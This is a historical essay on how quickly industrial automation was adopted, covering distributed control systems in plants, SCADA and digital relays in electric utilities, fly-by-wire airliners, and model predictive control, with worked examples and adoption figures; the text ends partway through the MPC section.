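*Outlook for computer process control* (Herman, Ball and Lyon, 1970), a Bureau of Labor Statistics study, describes how computer control changed the operator's job on a catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into gasoline. Before the change, the operator adjusted the analog controllers by hand. Afterwards, the computer ran much of the process and logged the data, but the operator still did some of the control and could take over any part of the unit in an emergency.

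### Many small processors

Honeywell, an American maker of control equipment, had been working on a digital loop controller since 1969 but could not make one reliable and cheap enough. *Three decades of DCS technology* (McMahon, 2005) dates the solution to 1974, when Intel announced the 8080, a microprocessor that could run several control loops by itself. Honeywell installed the first trial versions of its TDC 2000 in 1975, at sites including an Exxon refinery in Ontario and a copper smelter in Utah. Yokogawa, a Japanese instrument maker, launched its CENTUM system the same year.

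In a DCS, a data link called the control bus connects the controllers to the operator stations, which show the control loops on screens. Konishi explains in *CENTUM-History* that the screens reproduced the functions of the old instrument panel and that the controllers also took over logic that relays had performed. Operators could still use much of what they knew, as electricians could with the PLC's ladder diagrams.

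The layout limits how far a failure spreads. Suppose a plant has 200 loops and 25 controllers, each running eight loops.

1. Each controller takes measurements from its own sensors and sends commands to its own valves. It also stores the setpoints and constants for its loops, so it needs nothing from the bus to keep controlling.
2. If the bus or an operator station fails, the loops keep running at their last setpoints. Operators may lose sight of them until someone repairs the fault or they move to another station.
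3. If a controller fails, its eight loops stop and the other 192 carry on. Operators can work eight valves by hand for an hour, which they could not do with 200.
4. The plant can keep a spare controller for a group of working ones, so it no longer needs a complete analog panel as backup.

Dividing the loops among small controllers prevents a single controller failure from stopping the whole plant, which was the risk that had made users pay for analog backup. Designers still have to protect the parts that the controllers share, such as the power supply. The average loop does not become more reliable. If one central computer runs 200 loops and fails three times a year, it causes 600 loop stoppages a year. If 25 small controllers run eight loops each and each also fails three times a year, their 75 failures again cause 600 loop stoppages.

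Cheap microprocessors removed the extra cost that Williams had described, and plants did not have to wait for an extremely reliable central computer. A supervisory computer could still send setpoints to the controllers over the bus, and plants later ran MPC on top of a DCS in the same way.

### New plants first, existing plants later

Nobody appears to have published a yearly count of process plants with a DCS, so the dates of its spread have to come from manufacturers' behaviour, shipments and the recollections of people in the industry.

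The best evidence about new plants is what the makers of analog equipment did. Foxboro's analog controllers were generally considered the best in the industry, and its leading analog line dated only from 1972. Taylor Instruments introduced a screen-based display system for analog controllers at the 1976 trade show where Honeywell formally unveiled the TDC 2000, but replaced it with a DCS within a few years. McMahon says that Foxboro and Taylor held out as long as they could to protect their analog sales, then joined the DCS market in the early 1980s. They would probably have waited longer if buyers of new plants had still been choosing analog panels. It is therefore reasonable to date the changeover in new plants to the first half of the 1980s, although the dates come from one industry columnist.

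American shipments give a rough check. According to McMahon, manufacturers shipped $420 million of these systems in 1981, the first year with a separate category, $1,039 million in 1989 and $1,546 million in 1996. The series starts six years after the first installations, so it misses early adoption. It also includes sales to new plants, conversions of analog plants and replacements of older digital systems, and inflation probably accounts for some of the rise. Shipments fell to $689 million in 2003, but McMahon suspects that manufacturers had begun to report part of the business as software or services.

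Existing plants switched to DCSs later. Konishi, who had worked on CENTUM since 1981, writes that DCSs spread dramatically through Japan's process industries in the late 1980s and early 1990s as companies modernized their plants. That is roughly 12 to 17 years after the launch and several years after the analog makers gave way. This account is a vendor executive's recollection and covers only Japan, but the delay is what one would expect, since a plant with a working analog panel has less reason to buy a DCS than a plant with no controls.

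*Controllers and Control Systems* (2015), from the magazine *Control*, describes the DCS as the brain and central nervous system of the typical process plant. It applies the name even to systems assembled from PLCs and personal computers, which makes adoption look wider than it would under the original definition. ScienceBlog's web article *Process Control History* says that analog instruments still control 90% of global production, while almost all new plants and expansions get a DCS. The contrast between old and new plants is plausible, but the 90% figure deserves little weight because the article is undated and gives no source for it.

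Konishi wrote in about 2011 that the DCSs of the late 1980s and early 1990s were approaching replacement after 20 years of use. Yokogawa sells the replacements, so it had an interest in saying they were due. If 20 years is typical, a plant that converted in 1990 would have bought its second DCS around 2010 and would buy its third around 2030. Many DCS sales today are therefore replacements in plants that gave up analog control decades ago.

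### What forecasters expected

Forecasters in the first wave were too optimistic about costs. Kloch and Schoeffler's 1964 article, published when the savings still looked large, presented direct digital control as a way for electronic process control to win wide acceptance. A more cautious writer, in *Industrial Process Control* (1963), observed that few of the available control improvements were in use even in the newest plants and expected general acceptance to take many years. The 1977 refinery figures support the cautious view.

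Williams made the most precise forecast. He wrote in 1969 that digital control would replace analog control in essentially all new plants once computers became five times as fast, four times as reliable and five times cheaper. He expected improvements close to these by 1975. He illustrated them with a Stanford Research Institute design for a plant with 1,250 loops, in which five computers would run 250 loops each and a sixth would stand by. The design would cost $550,000, compared with $2.5 million to $3 million for an equivalent system in 1969.

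Williams was right that new plants would go digital, and the equipment that made them digital did arrive in 1975. But he had expected central computers to become good enough for plants to trust them with hundreds of loops. The successful products instead ran only a few loops on each processor, and in most plants the DCS made such a central computer unnecessary.

Forecasters in the late 1970s made the opposite error. Market analysts expected analog control to decline, but McMahon recalls that nobody anticipated how quickly or completely it would. They could extrapolate from nearly two decades of slow progress with central computers, while the product that would soon replace analog panels was only a few years old. In 1979, the Bureau of Labor Statistics predicted that practically all future refineries would have process control computers, which was a safe forecast but included no date for existing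 refineries.

### Starting the clock in 1959 or 1975

The time digital control took to reach the same two milestones differs greatly depending on which of three possible starting dates is used. The table uses 1982 for "the early 1980s" and 1990 for the middle of Japan's conversion period.

| Milestone | From 1959, first control computer | From 1962, first direct digital control | From 1975, first DCS |
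|---|---|---|---|
| Leading analog makers sell DCSs (about 1982) | 23 years | 20 years | 7 years |
| DCSs spread through existing Japanese plants (about 1990) | 31 years | 28 years | 15 years |

These are not 10–90 times, since nobody knows what share of plants had adopted the technology at either milestone. In the second row, the result is Japanese but the starting dates come partly from America and Britain. Even so, starting from 1959 instead of 1975 makes the interval about twice as long for existing plants and more than three times as long for the manufacturers.

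Mixing the waves produces worse errors. Nearly all the computers in the 1977 refinery count must have belonged to the first wave, because the TDC 2000 had barely gone on sale. Treating that count as a measure of DCS adoption since 1975 would imply that the DCS had reached a quarter of refineries in two years.

Counting from 1959 gives the time a technology takes to become ordinary after its first successful use in a working plant, while counting from 1975 gives the time it takes after vendors sell a product that plants can afford and trust. The second period is shorter but harder to apply in advance, because an engineer in 1965, watching the number of process computers grow sixfold in three years, had no way to know that the decisive product was ten years off. Applying the 15-year figure to machine learning assumes that its equivalent of the TDC 2000 is already on the market.

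## SCADA and digital relays in electric and water utilities

A process plant has its control loops on one site, so a DCS needs only short data links between controllers and operators. An electric utility's equipment is spread over hundreds or thousands of square miles, and before remote control someone had to be on site to read a meter or open a switch. SCADA made most of those trips unnecessary, starting with the high-voltage part of the grid. By 2008 nearly every sizeable American utility had a control centre with SCADA, but in 2012 at least half of the utilities that answered a federal survey question had almost no customers on automated local lines.

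### From attendants to control centres

A substation contains transformers, which change the voltage, and circuit breakers, which connect lines or cut them off. In the early twentieth century, attendants worked shifts in the larger substations. A dispatcher in a central office phoned an attendant, who threw the switch and called back to confirm. From about the 1920s, utilities replaced some attendants with equipment built from telephone-exchange parts. Pulses sent down a leased telephone line selected a breaker and opened or closed it, and a return signal lit a lamp on the dispatcher's panel.

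These systems showed a dispatcher a few substations at a time. In November 1965 a blackout spread across the northeastern United States and Ontario, and utilities responded by setting up a national reliability council in 1967. In the same period, utilities began to open control centres where digital computers gathered measurements from the whole network, displayed them on screens and sounded alarms. The early computer systems mostly used one vendor's equipment throughout. Later ones ran on shared computer networks with standard protocols, so a utility could mix suppliers and pass data to neighbouring utilities.

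Field equipment changed much later than the control centres. According to the Department of Energy's *2020 Smart Grid System Report* (2022), almost all devices on the American grid were electromechanical until the 1990s. In the mid-1990s, utilities began installing digital devices on local distribution systems, mainly to report their condition to the control centre. Devices that could also receive commands or act by themselves followed in the 2000s.

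### What a remote terminal unit does

A remote terminal unit, a rugged box wired to a substation's instruments and breakers, connects the substation to the control centre. Opening a breaker remotely typically takes five steps.

1. Every few seconds, the control centre's computer polls the unit, which replies with the latest voltages, currents and breaker positions.
2. The dispatcher sees an overloaded line on the screen and selects the breaker to open.
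3. The unit confirms which breaker the dispatcher has selected, without moving it. This step guards against a garbled message or a slip of the mouse.
4. The dispatcher confirms the command, and the unit closes a contact that energizes the breaker's trip coil.
5. The breaker opens, and the next poll shows its new position.

In a SCADA system, a dispatcher decides when to open a breaker, and a remote terminal unit carries out the command. Utilities have good reason to leave the decision to the dispatcher, because closing a breaker can energize a line that a repair crew is working on, and the dispatcher may know where the crew is only from a radio call. Most lines also need switching so rarely that automating the decision would save little labour.

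Some jobs cannot wait for a dispatcher. A protective relay can detect a fault within one or two cycles of the alternating current, about 16 to 33 milliseconds, and trip the breaker by itself. Balancing generation against demand is slower but never stops, and computers in the control centre handle it through automatic generation control. In its simplest form, the computer calculates an error for its area of the grid:

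E = (P − P₀) + β(f − 60)

A utility's control computer subtracts the scheduled flow of power to neighbouring areas from the actual flow. It then adds the grid frequency's deviation from its target (60 hertz in North America), multiplied by a constant for the area, to get an error in megawatts. Suppose the constant is 1,000 megawatts per hertz, exports are 30 megawatts below schedule and the frequency is 59.98 hertz. The error is −30 − 20 = −50 megawatts, so the computer signals its power stations to generate about 50 megawatts more, and it recalculates every few seconds. Utilities had this fully closed-loop control before most of their substations had digital equipment. It involves only the power stations, though, and most of a SCADA system's traffic is measurements for people to read. Among 15 utilities that gave a figure in 2012, the median had 148 SCADA points (individual measurements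 or controls) in each substation.

Water utilities use the same kind of equipment to monitor reservoirs and start pumps at unstaffed stations. Most of the percentages below come from federal interviews that covered only electricity companies, so they don't show how quickly water utilities adopted the equipment.

### Shares by layer

The Department of Energy's first *Metrics for the Smart Grid System Report*, from 2009, gives figures for several layers of the grid, and the Department's contractors later added figures for another layer. Feeders are the local lines that run from a substation towards customers.

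| Layer | Unit | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control centres | Utilities with more than 25,000 customers that had SCADA or similar systems | Almost all | 2008 |
| Substations | Utilities that had extended SCADA to substations | About 70% | About 2005 |
| Substations | Individual substations with automation | 10–12% | End of 2010 |
| Feeders | Feeder automation, unit unclear | About 20% | 2005–2007 |

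The first figure comes from a survey of 145 utilities in the United States and Canada by Newton-Evans, a market research company. Counting from the digital control centres of the late 1960s, SCADA took at most about 40 years to reach nearly all larger utilities, and possibly much less, because adoption had already levelled off by the time of the survey. For transmission, the high-voltage part of the grid, the Department described automation as already widespread but gave no percentage.

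The two substation figures are compatible, since 70% of utilities can have SCADA in some substations while only a tenth of all substations have automation. The definitions also differ. The Department of Energy's *Electricity Service Provider Interviews* (2012) defines automation in its 2010 interview glossary as something that "goes beyond traditional SCADA" and can include remote access to relay settings, fault records, video and voltage management. A substation with ordinary remote switching might therefore count as having SCADA but no automation.

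The 70% and 20% figures come from trade articles published in 2006 and 2007. The Department repeated both in its next edition without new measurements, so comparing the two editions doesn't show whether there was any growth.

### Three rounds of interviews

The Department of Energy also paid for its own interviews with utilities in 2008, 2010 and 2012. Its *Metrics for the Smart Grid System Report* (2012) covers the second round. *Smart Grid Status and Metrics Report Appendices* (Balducci, Antonopoulos and colleagues, 2014), which the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory prepared for the Department, covers the third.

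| Round | Utilities interviewed | Utilities that gave a substation figure | Automated share, weighted by substations owned | Plain average of utilities' shares | Median utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 21 | – | 28% | – | – |
| 2010 | 24 | 15 | 47.7% | 55% | 50% |
| 2012 | 30 | 18 | 85.7% | 60.9% | 79% |

The weighted share tripled in four years, and Balducci and colleagues call the last increase significant. But the plain average, which counts all utilities equally whatever their size, rose by only six points from 2010 to 2012. Assuming a ceiling of 100%, the weighted figures for those two years imply a 10–90 time of about 5 years, and the plain averages imply about 36.

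The 5-year figure is hard to believe for equipment that lasts decades. Changes in the sample probably explain much of the jump. Only 13 of the 24 utilities from 2010 took part again in 2012, and at least nine of the 2012 participants were subsidiaries of a single company, FirstEnergy. The question also changed, from the percentage of "automated substations" to the percentage of "automated distribution substations". In 2010 the weighted share was below the plain average, so utilities with many substations were behind the others, but by 2012 they were far ahead. If that change were real, the largest companies would have had to refit a large part of their networks in two years.

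The 2012 answers also varied widely. A quarter of the utilities put their share at 11.5% or less, and at least a quarter reported 100%. Some of that variation may come from utilities defining automation differently. Balducci and colleagues warn against applying results from such small samples to the whole industry. The interviews do support the looser conclusion that by 2012 many large utilities considered most of their substations automated.

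These percentages don't distinguish substations that only report their condition from those that act by themselves. In 2009 the Department suggested a scale that would have made this distinction. At the lowest level, people do all the switching. At successively higher levels, devices detect a fault and offer several options, recommend one, or carry one out once an operator approves. At the highest level, devices act first and notify the operator afterwards. The later rounds kept the single percentage, so they don't show how closed-loop control spread over time.

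### Feeders

Feeder automation usually closes the loop. Suppose a feeder has three sections separated by switches, and a tree falls on the middle section. The breaker at the substation trips and all three sections lose power. Without automation, a crew drives along the line to find the tree, opens the switches on either side by hand, and reconnects the undamaged sections. With automation, the switches locate the damaged section, isolate it, and restore the first section from the substation and the third from a neighbouring feeder, often within about a minute.

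This saves the most time where crews have to travel far. The Department's 2009 report singled out the long rural feeders of West Virginia, where linemen may drive for hours. A strategist at General Electric, which sells such equipment, estimated in 2012 that feeder automation would pay for itself in under three years.

Few utilities had acted on that kind of estimate. In the 2012 interviews, 17 utilities gave the percentage of their customers on automated circuits. The median was 0% and the unweighted average 4.7%. Weighting by customers raised the average to 21%, so at least one large utility must have been well ahead. The share of load on automated circuits, which 14 utilities reported, was only 0.1%. A fifth of customers would be unlikely to use a thousandth of the electricity, so some respondents probably read the two questions differently. Balducci and colleagues suggest that the low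 values may come from proof-of-concept projects.

Part of the reason was the cost of preparing networks for automation. The Department noted that many utilities had no digital system for managing their distribution networks and would need large-scale renovations to install the sensors that automation relies on. Engineers also had few ways to model how the new devices would affect a network, so the devices were hard to justify to managers and regulators.

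### Digital protective relays

Protective relays have always acted without human approval, so their switch to microprocessors is a cleaner test of how fast utilities will trust a computer to act alone. In one common electromechanical design, current from the line turns a metal disc against a spring. A larger current turns it faster, and when the disc has turned far enough it closes a contact that trips the breaker. Microprocessor relays, introduced about 1979, sample the current many times per cycle, calculate its size and compare it with stored limits. They can also check their own circuits, record each fault and report to the control centre.

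At first, many utilities left the old relays in place as backup. Process plants had kept analog controllers beside their first control computers because of a similar risk. One microprocessor relay could do the work of several electromechanical ones, so a single failed power supply could disable all of those functions, and a programming error could affect every relay of the same model. A relay may also wait years for a fault, so a utility with a few new relays needed a long time to gather evidence that they worked. Leaving the old relays connected cost little, since the utility already owned them, and after each fault engineers could compare how the old and new relays had responded.

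The same three rounds of interviews recorded the share of relays that were microprocessor-based. It was 20% in 2008, a weighted 13.4% in 2010, and 41.5% in 2012, when 17 utilities answered.

At least one of the two weighted relay shares published for 2010 must be wrong. Utilities reported how many electromechanical and microprocessor relays they had, so the two shares should add up to 100%. The plain averages do, but the weighted shares, 46.4% and 13.4%, add up to only 59.8%. As a result, Balducci and colleagues could report that both kinds of relay had increased their share by 2012. The plain average for microprocessor relays was 42.1% in 2010 and 41.9% in 2012, which suggests no growth. The safest reading is that microprocessor relays made up about two-fifths of the relays at these utilities in 2012, some 33 years after the technology appeared.

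Replacement rates could account for most of that delay. If relays last 40 years and utilities replace one-fortieth of them each year, buying only digital relays from 1995 onwards would bring the digital share to about 42% by 2012. The 1995 date was chosen to fit, but it is consistent with the Department's account of a grid that remained almost entirely electromechanical until the 1990s.

Counting relays also understates how much of the grid the digital ones protect. A typical feeder might have four electromechanical relays, one for each of its three phases and one for ground faults, and a single microprocessor relay can replace all four. If a utility has converted half of its feeders, only one in five of its relays is digital, but those relays protect half of its feeders.

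### The 2009 grants

In 2009 the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, a recession stimulus package, set aside $3.4 billion for grants covering up to half the cost of grid projects. *Smart Grid Status and Metrics Report* (Balducci, Weimar and Kirkham, 2014) counts 99 projects worth $8 billion, including the utilities' own money. For comparison, American utilities spent $80 billion on transmission and distribution in 2019 alone.

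The grants reached only a small part of the country's substations and feeders. The Department listed 671 substation automation projects, equivalent to 5% of the 12,466 substations it counted. A programme of that size could not by itself have raised the national share by 38 percentage points, which is another reason to doubt the interview figures. The grants affected about 4% of the country's roughly 160,000 feeders. By September 2012 they had helped pay for 6,770 automated feeder switches, which cost $376 million in total, or about $56,000 each. One switch on each remaining feeder at that price would cost about $8.5 billion, more than the whole programme.

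Phasor measurement units showed the clearest acceleration. They measure voltage and current about 30 times a second and time-stamp the readings using satellite clocks, so engineers can compare distant parts of the grid at the same instant. Networks had about 166 of these units before the Act and nearly 1,700 by December 2013, a tenfold rise in under five years. They were easy to add quickly because planners expected a total of well over 1,000 to give operators a view of nearly the whole high-voltage grid, because they replaced no existing equipment, and because utilities could install them without letting them control anything.

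The largest share of the money, about 56%, went to smart meters. Utilities had 6.7 million of them in 2007 and 36 million in 2012, and the grants helped pay for about 12 million of the 29 million added. Some utilities would have bought meters without help, so 12 million is an upper limit on the number the grants directly added.

Utilities were slower to spend on distribution equipment than on meters. By September 2012 they had spent about three-quarters of the expected total on meters and customer systems ($3.4 billion of $4.5 billion), but less than half of the expected total on distribution equipment ($1.16 billion of $2.5 billion). Of the 99 projects, 48 aimed to make local supply more reliable, and most of those were still installing and testing devices or connecting them to other systems. Four had reported results, with outages 11% to 49% less frequent. Those four were the quickest to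 finish, so the others may not have done as well.

The subsidy halved the price for the utilities that received it, but they still had to make the new equipment work with the old. In its 2020 report, the Department of Energy estimated that testing, demonstrating and deploying a new system on the grid can take more than ten years.

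## Fly-by-wire in airliners

The spread of fly-by-wire is much easier to follow than that of substation automation, on which surveys of electric utilities disagree. Aviation databases record commercial jet flights by aircraft type. According to Airbus's *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025*, fly-by-wire jets made 59% of the world's 35.2 million commercial jet flights in 2025. The first of these jets, the Airbus A320, had entered service 37 years earlier. Fleets switched to fly-by-wire much later than designers of new airliners did, in large part because the Boeing 737, an older aircraft, stayed in production.

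### From the sidestick to the control surfaces

Pilots steer an aircraft by moving hinged surfaces on its wings and tail. Hydraulic actuators push these surfaces against the airflow. *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft* (Briere, Favre and Traverse, 2001) describes the A320's system, which keeps the hydraulic actuators of older airliners but commands them through computers and wires instead of rods and cables.

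When the pilot pulls back on the sidestick, a small lever beside the seat, the computers set a target load factor, the ratio of the wings' lift to the aircraft's weight. Accelerometers and gyroscopes measure the aircraft's actual load factor and rate of rotation, and the computers calculate how far to move the elevators, the tail surfaces that pitch the nose up or down. Actuators move the elevators, the sensors measure the result, and the cycle repeats. If a gust disturbs the aircraft, the computers correct for it without any input from the pilot. The pilot in effect chooses a setpoint, as an operator does at a DCS screen, and the computers do the regulatory control.

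The computers also keep the aircraft inside a safe range, called the flight envelope. On the A320 they hold the load factor between −1 and 2.5, the nose between 15° down and 30° up, and the bank angle within about 65°. They also limit speed. They limit the angle at which the wings meet the air because the wings stall and lose lift above a certain angle. Close to that angle, the engines go to full thrust wherever the thrust levers are set. A pilot dodging another aircraft can therefore pull the stick hard without stalling or overstressing the airframe.

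Five computers share this work, and any one of them can keep the aircraft flying. Each has a command channel, which calculates the orders to the actuators, and a monitoring channel with its own processor and software, which checks those orders. If the two channels' results differ by more than a set amount for long enough, the computer disconnects itself and another takes over.

A single design error could make identical computers all fail, a weakness shared by the paired central computers that Williams proposed for process plants. Airbus therefore used two types of computer, which separate teams built around different microprocessors. The system runs four different software packages, although one could have done the same work.

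Having two types of computer has justified the extra cost at least twice, according to Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*. On one A320 flight, the air conditioning failed and the temperature rose. Both computers of one type shut down because a batch contained a component that could not withstand the specified heat, but the computers of the other type remained available. On an A340, a peculiar fault in a single component temporarily disabled all three primary computers.

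Failures elsewhere reduce the system's abilities in stages. If too few sensors remain to check one another, the computers drop the envelope limits and move the surfaces in direct proportion to the stick's movement. If all five computers stop, the A320's pilots still have mechanical links to the rudder and the horizontal stabilizer, the tail surface that carries the elevators.

### Concorde, fighters and an Apollo computer

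Concorde, which first flew in 1969, was the first civil aircraft with electrical flight controls. Its computers were analog, and it had a complete mechanical backup. On 25 May 1972 NASA flew an F-8 fighter with no mechanical backup. Its main controller was a digital guidance computer from the Apollo programme, with 38K of memory according to NASA, and its backup was an analog electronic system.

*Computers Take Flight* (Tomayko, 2000), a NASA history, follows the F-8 through 211 flights over 13 years. Software was the hardest part. The later version had three computers running identical programs, so a single programming error could stop all three. Giving each computer a different program would have tripled the cost of checking, and checking one program had nearly been more than the project could handle. In 1984 and 1985 NASA tested a cheaper remedy, a simple backup program stored in the same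 three computers. Pilots switched to it 22 times in six flights without trouble.

Combat aircraft had the strongest reason to adopt fly-by-wire. A naturally stable aircraft needs a large tail, which adds weight and drag and makes the aircraft slower to turn. An unstable one can be smaller and more agile, but a human pilot cannot correct its movements quickly enough. The American F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft could not fly without computers. Tomayko writes that within ten years of the F-8's first digital flight, designers of new military aircraft were using only digital controls.

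Airliners had less to gain from fly-by-wire. Boeing once estimated that a less stable version of its KC-135 tanker would have an airframe 25% lighter, but Briere and colleagues report that Airbus expected no significant gain from reducing stability beyond a certain point. The A320 stayed stable enough to fly on its mechanical backup, so fly-by-wire improved the aircraft but was not essential. Boeing launched the 757 and 767 in the early 1980s without digital flight controls, although it had built a prototype cargo aircraft with a partly fly-by-wire system in the mid-1970s.

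Airbus and its partner Aerospatiale moved to full fly-by-wire in steps. Between 1978 and 1983 they tested sidesticks and new control software on a Concorde and an A300. The A310 of 1983 used digital computers for its flaps, slats and spoilers, which a crew can manage without. The A320, which first flew in 1987, extended computer control to the surfaces essential for flight.

### How regulators approved the A320

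Airbus applied for approval of the A320 on 7 February 1984. The existing rules assumed mechanical controls. When rules don't cover a design, regulators write special conditions, which are extra requirements for that one aircraft. *The Certification Challenge of the High Technology Aircraft of the 1990's* (Holt, 1987), written by an employee of the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), put the number for the A320 at about 25.

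The main requirement in the FAA's *Special Conditions* (1988) was that the manufacturer make total loss of the electronic controls "extremely improbable" if the aircraft could not land safely without them. Traverse and colleagues translate that phrase as a probability of one in a billion per flight hour.

Nobody can test for a failure rate of one per billion flight hours, since one aircraft would have to fly for about 114,000 years to log that many. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts. If a computer fails once in 10,000 hours, the chance that three particular computers all fail in the same hour is one in a trillion, provided they fail independently. A software error or a fire can break that assumption, and engineers can't assign a failure rate to a design mistake. Airbus dealt with these risks through dissimilar computers, separate wiring routes and strict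 development procedures, which regulators judged by inspection without assigning a probability.

The FAA published its proposed conditions in October 1987 and answered the objections a year later. One commenter wanted a completely independent mechanical backup. The FAA refused, citing the record of fly-by-wire on military aircraft, the space shuttle and the secondary controls of airliners, as well as the A320's mechanical rudder and stabilizer links. Others worried that neither pilot could feel what the other was doing, because their sidesticks were not connected. The FAA accepted that a connection was highly desirable but did not consider its absence unsafe. After an A320 crashed in France before the American approval, an organization that had observed the investigation asked for more flight-recorder data, and the FAA changed its requirements to grant most of the request.

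France, Germany, Britain and the Netherlands jointly certified the A320 in February 1988, four years after the application. Airbus was still designing and testing the aircraft for most of those four years, so the approval process itself added less time than that. The FAA scheduled its approval for 15 December, ten months after the European one. It later applied the rules written for the A320 to the A318, A319 and A321, and was still updating them in 2012.

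### The share of flights

Airbus sorts jets into four generations, and the fourth has fly-by-wire and envelope limits. Its figures cover jets with more than 40 seats, almost all Western-built, and leave out business jets and propeller aircraft. Counting flights gives extra weight to short-haul jets, which make several trips a day. The table gives the fourth generation's share of flights at ten-year intervals and the 10–90 time that each decade's growth implies on a logistic curve, for two assumed ceilings.

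| Year | All flights (millions) | Fly-by-wire share | Fly-by-wire flights (millions) | Other flights (millions) | 10–90 time, 100% ceiling | 10–90 time, 62% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 15.8 | 6% | 0.9 | 14.9 | – | – |
| 2005 | 23.1 | 22% | 5.1 | 18.0 | 30 years | 27 years |
| 2015 | 30.7 | 48% | 14.7 | 16.0 | 37 years | 24 years |
| 2025 | 35.2 | 59% | 20.8 | 14.4 | 99 years | 25 years |

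Other editions of the report support these shares. The previous edition gives 5% for 1994, 20% for 2004, 45% for 2014 and 59% for 2024. The three intervals between those years imply 10–90 times of 28, 37 and 78 years. The 1958–2019 edition gives 34% for about 2009 and 52% for 2019. Airbus revises its flight counts, so editions can differ by a percentage point or two. For example, the 1958–2016 edition put the 2016 share at 47.5%, below the 48% that Airbus now reports for 2015.

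No logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% fits this record. One drawn through the 1995 and 2005 shares would have given 55% for 2015 and 85% for 2025, which are 7 and 26 points too high. The slowdown between 2015 and 2025 is too large to come from rounding, though its exact size is uncertain, as the gap between 78 and 99 years shows.

A curve with a ceiling of 62% and a steady 10–90 time of about 25 years fits the data almost perfectly. The fit is weak evidence, because the ceiling was adjusted to match only four data points. The curve also implies that fly-by-wire has nearly finished spreading and will account for only 61% of flights in 2035. If the share instead keeps growing towards 100% at the pace of the last decade, it will reach about 69% by then. Which projection is closer depends mostly on which aircraft airlines buy.

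### The 737 and the age of the fleet

The 737 is the A320's main competitor on short routes. Boeing has updated it repeatedly without converting it to full fly-by-wire, and Airbus places the 737 Classic, NG and MAX in the third generation. Boeing delivered the first MAX in 2017, 29 years after the A320 entered service.

Fly-by-wire spread slowly partly because airlines kept buying jets without it, and long aircraft lifetimes alone cannot explain the delay. If every jet delivered from 1988 onwards had had fly-by-wire, and jets lasted 25 years, almost the whole fleet would have had it by 2013. In 2015, jets with fly-by-wire still made less than half of all flights.

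Airlines often replaced old jets with new ones that had conventional controls. Between 1995 and 2005 they retired much of the second generation, designed in the 1960s and 1970s. Third-generation jets, which still had conventional controls, made about 7.5 million more flights in 2005 than in 1995, while fly-by-wire jets made about 4.1 million more. The third-generation fleet was apparently still growing between the end of 2016 and the end of 2019, from 11,626 aircraft to 12,068, though data revisions may account for part of that rise.

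Jets without fly-by-wire made nearly as many flights in 2025 as in 1995. Fly-by-wire gained share mainly because jets that had it made most of the additional flights. Airbus does not break down the third generation by model, so its figures do not show how many of the flights without fly-by-wire were made by the 737. But the 737 is the only jet of that generation still built in large numbers. Airbus expected aircraft delivered in 2019 to be in service for more than 20 years, so the 737 MAX will keep the fly-by-wire share down into the 2040s.

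The market has so few manufacturers that each one's choices matter a great deal. Airbus aircraft made 79% of all fly-by-wire flights in 2025. Only about a quarter of flights by other makers' jets were fly-by-wire.

New designs changed over much faster. Boeing's first all-new airliner after the A320, the 777, entered service with fly-by-wire in 1995. Every all-new design on Airbus's list since then has had it, including the A350, the Boeing 787 and China's C919. The airliners that entered service after 1988 without it, such as the MD-11, the Boeing 717 and the later 737s, were developments of older aircraft. A forecaster who counted only all-new designs would have called the transition complete by the mid-1990s, when fly-by-wire jets made 6% of flights. They did not make half of all flights until about 2017.

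### Loss-of-control accidents

Loss of control in flight caused 32% of fatal jet accidents between 2005 and 2025, more than any other category, and it is the danger that the envelope limits address most directly. Over the whole record, Airbus reports a 91% lower rate of such accidents for fly-by-wire jets than for third-generation jets. The 1958–2016 edition reported a 75% reduction.

The last ten years give a fairer comparison than the whole record, because third-generation jets also flew in the 1980s, when flying was more dangerous for other reasons. In those ten years, third-generation jets had about 0.06 fatal loss-of-control accidents per million flights, and fly-by-wire jets had none in roughly 160 million flights. At the older jets' rate, those flights would have produced about ten accidents, so the gap is unlikely to be luck. Differences in airlines, routes and pilots between the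 two generations could still account for part of it.

Airbus has an interest in the result, since it built most of the aircraft in the safer group, and it also chose the accident categories. Its loss-of-control category excludes accidents caused mainly by a system failure, so a crash caused by faulty flight controls would fall under another category. The rate for all fatal accidents includes such crashes, and it is also lower for fly-by-wire jets, at 0.04 per million flights over ten years against 0.14. Those figures leave out the June 2025 crash of a Boeing 787, also a fly-by-wire jet, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not established the cause when Airbus published. Including it would raise the fly-by-wire rate by less than 0.01.

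The difference is probably real, but it gives airlines little reason to replace aircraft early. A rate of 0.14 per million is one fatal accident in about seven million flights, so an airline with sound 737s can reasonably keep flying them until they wear out.

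## Model predictive control in refineries and chemical plants

Model predictive control spread slowly through refineries, even though refineries, unlike airlines, did not have to wait for new equipment. Shell first used the method in 1973, and by 2009 almost all refineries had some form of it, according to Ford (2009) in the magazine *Control*. Ford added that a large portion of the installed controllers were no longer in use.

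### How the controller works out each move

An MPC controller contains a model of how the plant responds to each adjustment. Engineers usually build the model from experiments on the plant, such as raising the fuel flow to a furnace by one unit, holding it there and recording the temperature. Suppose the temperature is 2°C higher after one minute, 3°C higher after two, and 4°C higher from the third minute on. These three numbers, called the step response, are the whole model of how that fuel flow affects that temperature. If an operator asks for a temperature 8°C higher, the controller repeats four steps every minute.

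1. It predicts the temperature over the next three minutes. A fuel increase of Δu gives rises of 2Δu, 3Δu and 4Δu.
2. It finds the increase that brings the predictions closest to the setpoint without breaking any limit, such as the maximum opening of the valve.
3. It applies the first move only, even if it has planned several.
4. It measures the temperature, corrects its predictions and starts again.

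"Closest" has a precise meaning. In the form Shell used, the controller minimizes

J = Σ (r − ŷ_j)² + λ Σ (Δu_j)²

where r is the setpoint, ŷ_j is the predicted temperature j minutes ahead, Δu_j is each planned move, and λ is a penalty on moving. With a single planned move, the furnace calculation is

J = (8 − 2Δu)² + (8 − 3Δu)² + (8 − 4Δu)² + λ(Δu)²

which is smallest when Δu = 72/(29 + λ). Without a penalty, the controller adds 2.48 units of fuel, which reduces the early errors but takes the temperature almost 2°C past the setpoint by the third minute. With λ = 7 it adds exactly 2 units and the prediction settles on the setpoint.

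Suppose the model predicts a rise of 4°C after a minute, but the thermometer shows 3.5°C. The controller treats the half-degree shortfall as lasting, subtracts it from every prediction and solves the problem again, which gives another 0.24 units of fuel. This correction lets MPC work with a model that is somewhat wrong.

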